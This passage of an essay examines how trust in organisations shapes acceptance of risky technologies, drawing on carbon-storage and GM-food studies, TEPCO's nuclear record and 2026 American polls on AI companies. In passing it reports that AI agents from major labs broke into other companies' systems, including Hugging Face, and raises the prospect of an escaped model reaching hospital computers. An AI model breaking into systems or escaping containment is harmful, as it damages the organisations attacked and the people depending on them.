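A good experiment would change people's trust in an organisation while keeping the technology the same, then measure acceptance. The reverse experiment would change their feelings about the technology and test whether this also changed their trust in its managers. Researchers could also survey people who live near one company's plant before and after a scandal at that company, and compare their answers with those of people who live near a similar plant run by somebody else.

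*Competence‐Based and Integrity‐Based Trust as Predictors of Acceptance* describes experiments in which people learned whether an organisation supported or opposed capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground. The organisation's position had more influence on how people saw the technology's risks and benefits, and on whether they accepted it, when they trusted the organisation's competence.

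This is good evidence that trust can affect acceptance, but the effect depends on what the trusted party says. People who trust a competent organisation become less willing to accept a technology that it opposes. An AI company that gives a respected assessor more access may therefore lose public support if the assessor finds serious problems. Poortinga and Pidgeon could still be right about GM food, because many people had firm opinions about it. Carbon storage was unfamiliar to most people, so they had more reason to rely on an organisation's judgement.

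### Certificates and disclosure

In their 2004 survey, Poortinga and Pidgeon also asked what would help maintain trust in the regulation of GM crops. The most important conditions included labelling GM products, making companies liable for damage, and having a test that could detect GM ingredients. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful, as it did for American banks, and a test would let others check the companies' claims.

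Experiments suggest that a certification label can raise acceptance. In 2023 Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues showed 302 people descriptions of AI systems with and without a label saying that an auditor had found the system trustworthy. The label increased people's trust and their willingness to use the systems, particularly when the stakes were high. But participants could not check the quality of the audit, so the same label would presumably have had the same effect if the audit had been worthless.

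Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, a well-known online privacy certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little checking, and dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal.

Disclosure has had mixed effects on trust. In a 2016 experiment by René Kizilcec, an algorithm adjusted the grades that students had received from their classmates. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. More detail, including the original grades, eliminated this benefit. The explanation made no difference to students who got the grade they expected.

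Disclosure can also reassure people about something they dislike. In 2016 Vermont began requiring labels on GM food, which some opponents of the law expected to frighten shoppers. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that opposition to GM food in Vermont instead fell by 19% compared with the rest of the country. A label lets shoppers avoid GM food, so it gives them some control as well as information. People living near a nuclear plant cannot avoid it so easily, so disclosure may reassure them less. Georgia's full hand count of the 2020 presidential vote also failed to persuade many voters who had already decided that the election was stolen.

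### TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant

The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Niigata Prefecture, on the west coast of Japan, has seven reactors and is the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also ran Fukushima Daiichi, owns the plant. The electricity goes mainly to the Tokyo region, so people in Niigata get little of the power even though they bear much of the risk.

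In August 2002 the Japanese government revealed that TEPCO had falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants, including Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, for many years. The company's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 it had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks. In 2007 it admitted further cases, including one from 1992 in which Kashiwazaki-Kariwa staff had made a broken cooling pump appear to work so that a reactor would pass a government inspection. In July 2007 an earthquake shook the plant harder than its designers had allowed for. TEPCO at first understated the radioactivity of the water that leaked into the sea, though the leak was too small to threaten anyone's health.

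After the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down its reactors. The last reactor still running at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant stopped a year later. In December 2017, Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority decided that two of the plant's reactors met its stricter safety standards. But in September 2020 an employee used a colleague's pass to get into the control room, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, later admitted that intruder-detection equipment had been out of order without adequate substitutes. In April 2021 the regulator banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible. It lifted the ban in December 2023, after more than 4,000 hours of inspections.

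Japanese power companies also seek the local governor's consent before restarting a reactor, although the law does not require it. In autumn 2025, a Niigata Prefecture survey found that 60% of residents did not think the conditions for a restart had been met, and nearly 70% were worried about TEPCO running the plant. The regulator had been satisfied with the plant's security for almost two years by then, so its approval had evidently not reassured most residents. The governor's power to refuse resembles the citizens' board that impressed Slovic's students, but it had not made most people comfortable with TEPCO either.

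The governor, Hideyo Hanazumi, pointed out that residents who knew more about the plant's safety measures were more likely to favour a restart. The information may have persuaded them, or people who already supported the plant may have paid more attention to reassuring news. Hanazumi approved the restart in November 2025, and the prefectural assembly backed him the following month. TEPCO restarted reactor 6 on 21 January 2026, shut it down the next day after an alarm went off while its control rods were being withdrawn, and started it again on 9 February.

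Other companies restarted similar reactors more quickly after getting the regulator's approval. All three plants in the table use boiling-water reactors, as Fukushima Daiichi did.

| Plant | Company | Safety approval | Restart | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | TEPCO | December 2017 | January 2026 | about 8 years |
| Onagawa | Tohoku Electric | February 2020 | October 2024 | under 5 years |
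| Shimane | Chugoku Electric | September 2021 | December 2024 | just over 3 years |

Dislike of nuclear technology cannot easily explain this difference, so the comparison somewhat supports the view that trust in a particular operator affects acceptance. But it does not isolate the effect of trust, because the fuel ban and construction work also delayed TEPCO, and many people in Niigata resented taking risks for Tokyo's electricity.

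### American polls on AI companies in autumn 2026

Several pollsters surveyed Americans about AI in the months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers trust in AI company leaders and views on independent safety standards. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports an online poll by Reuters/Ipsos, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Pew Research Center's *Key finding* (2026) gives a more recent figure.

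| Poll | Sample | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults, margin of error 3 points | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not |
| Same poll | Same | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | National poll of adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none 45% |
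| Same poll | Same | Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| AP-NORC, reported 8 October | US adults | Pace of AI development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Pew, November | US adults | Confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests | 33% have confidence |

Pew's figure for tech leaders was the lowest of any group it asked about. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Respondents tended not to expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly on their own, and more wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

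Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of independent standards, even though it mentioned slower development as a drawback, but it did not ask who should write the standards. Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters a similar question in December 2025 (*Voters say go slow on AI development*), and 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. People can agree that somebody should check AI companies but disagree about whom they would trust to do it.

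The questions about trust are also very broad. On 13 November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked about the leaders "of major AI companies". Someone who answers "not very" may be thinking of jobs, electricity bills or an executive's politics. O'Neill would want to know what people trust the leaders to do. None of these polls asked about a specific safeguard, such as the isolation of test systems.

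### Using AI without trusting it

Americans are using AI more while saying they distrust it. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac telephone poll of 1,397 adults, 51% said they used AI for research, up from 37% in April 2025, and one in five said they asked it for medical advice. Only 21% trusted information from AI most or almost all of the time, nearly the same as a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

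Using a company's chatbot while distrusting its safeguards is less contradictory than it seems. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe chooses to take the risk and can judge the result herself, so she needs little trust in the company. She cannot judge whether the same company can keep its experimental models away from a hospital's computers. If she stopped using the chatbot, she would lose a convenience but be no safer from an escaped model. Her continued use is therefore poor evidence that her worries are insincere, and companies should not treat it as approval of their safeguards.

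Frequent users of AI tend to like AI companies more. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 41% of daily users in Britain have a favourable opinion of the companies and 34% an unfavourable one, while 76% of people who never use AI have an unfavourable opinion. As with riders in driverless taxis, the difference does not show that use improves opinion, because people who dislike the companies may avoid their products.

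### When distrust follows the evidence

If distrust follows the evidence, it should rise after failures and be greater for companies with worse records. Niigata residents' distrust of TEPCO fits this pattern fairly well. The company had falsified records and failed to secure its control room, and residents were worried about TEPCO in particular running the nuclear plant.

American distrust of AI companies follows specific events less closely, and it was widespread long before the 2026 attack. In July 2023, 82% of 1,001 voters said they did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), although the think tank that commissioned it favours a cautious approach to AI. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, up from 44% a year earlier. In September, after OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had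 broken into other companies' systems, the figure was 53%. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If the August sample was about the same size, however, chance could easily produce a three-point change.

Young Americans also seem to make little distinction between companies. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) describes a CNBC poll that asked people aged 18 to 34 about seven executives, including the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. More than two-thirds of respondents distrusted each executive to expand the use of AI responsibly. These companies have very different products and safety records, so most respondents were probably judging the industry as a whole.

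Distrust of these companies can still be reasonable. Some also run social media and other services that people have used for years, and bad experiences with those services are relevant evidence, though weaker for a newer firm such as Anthropic. Bearth and Siegrist (2021), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, question the habit of treating low public trust as a deficit that needs correcting.

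In August 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He doubted that public relations could repair it and suggested that "actually curing cancer" was one of the few things that might. A cure would be a good reason to value AI and would probably make people like the companies more. But it would be almost no evidence about whether those companies could contain a dangerous model, so any extra trust it created in their safeguards would be misplaced.

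Distrust can also do harm when people extend it too far. TEPCO's record was a good reason to doubt its statements about its own plants, but a much weaker reason to keep other companies' reactors closed. After Fukushima, Japan replaced much of its nuclear power with imported fuel, and electricity became more expensive. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people therefore used less heating, and that the additional deaths in cold weather outnumbered those caused by the accident.
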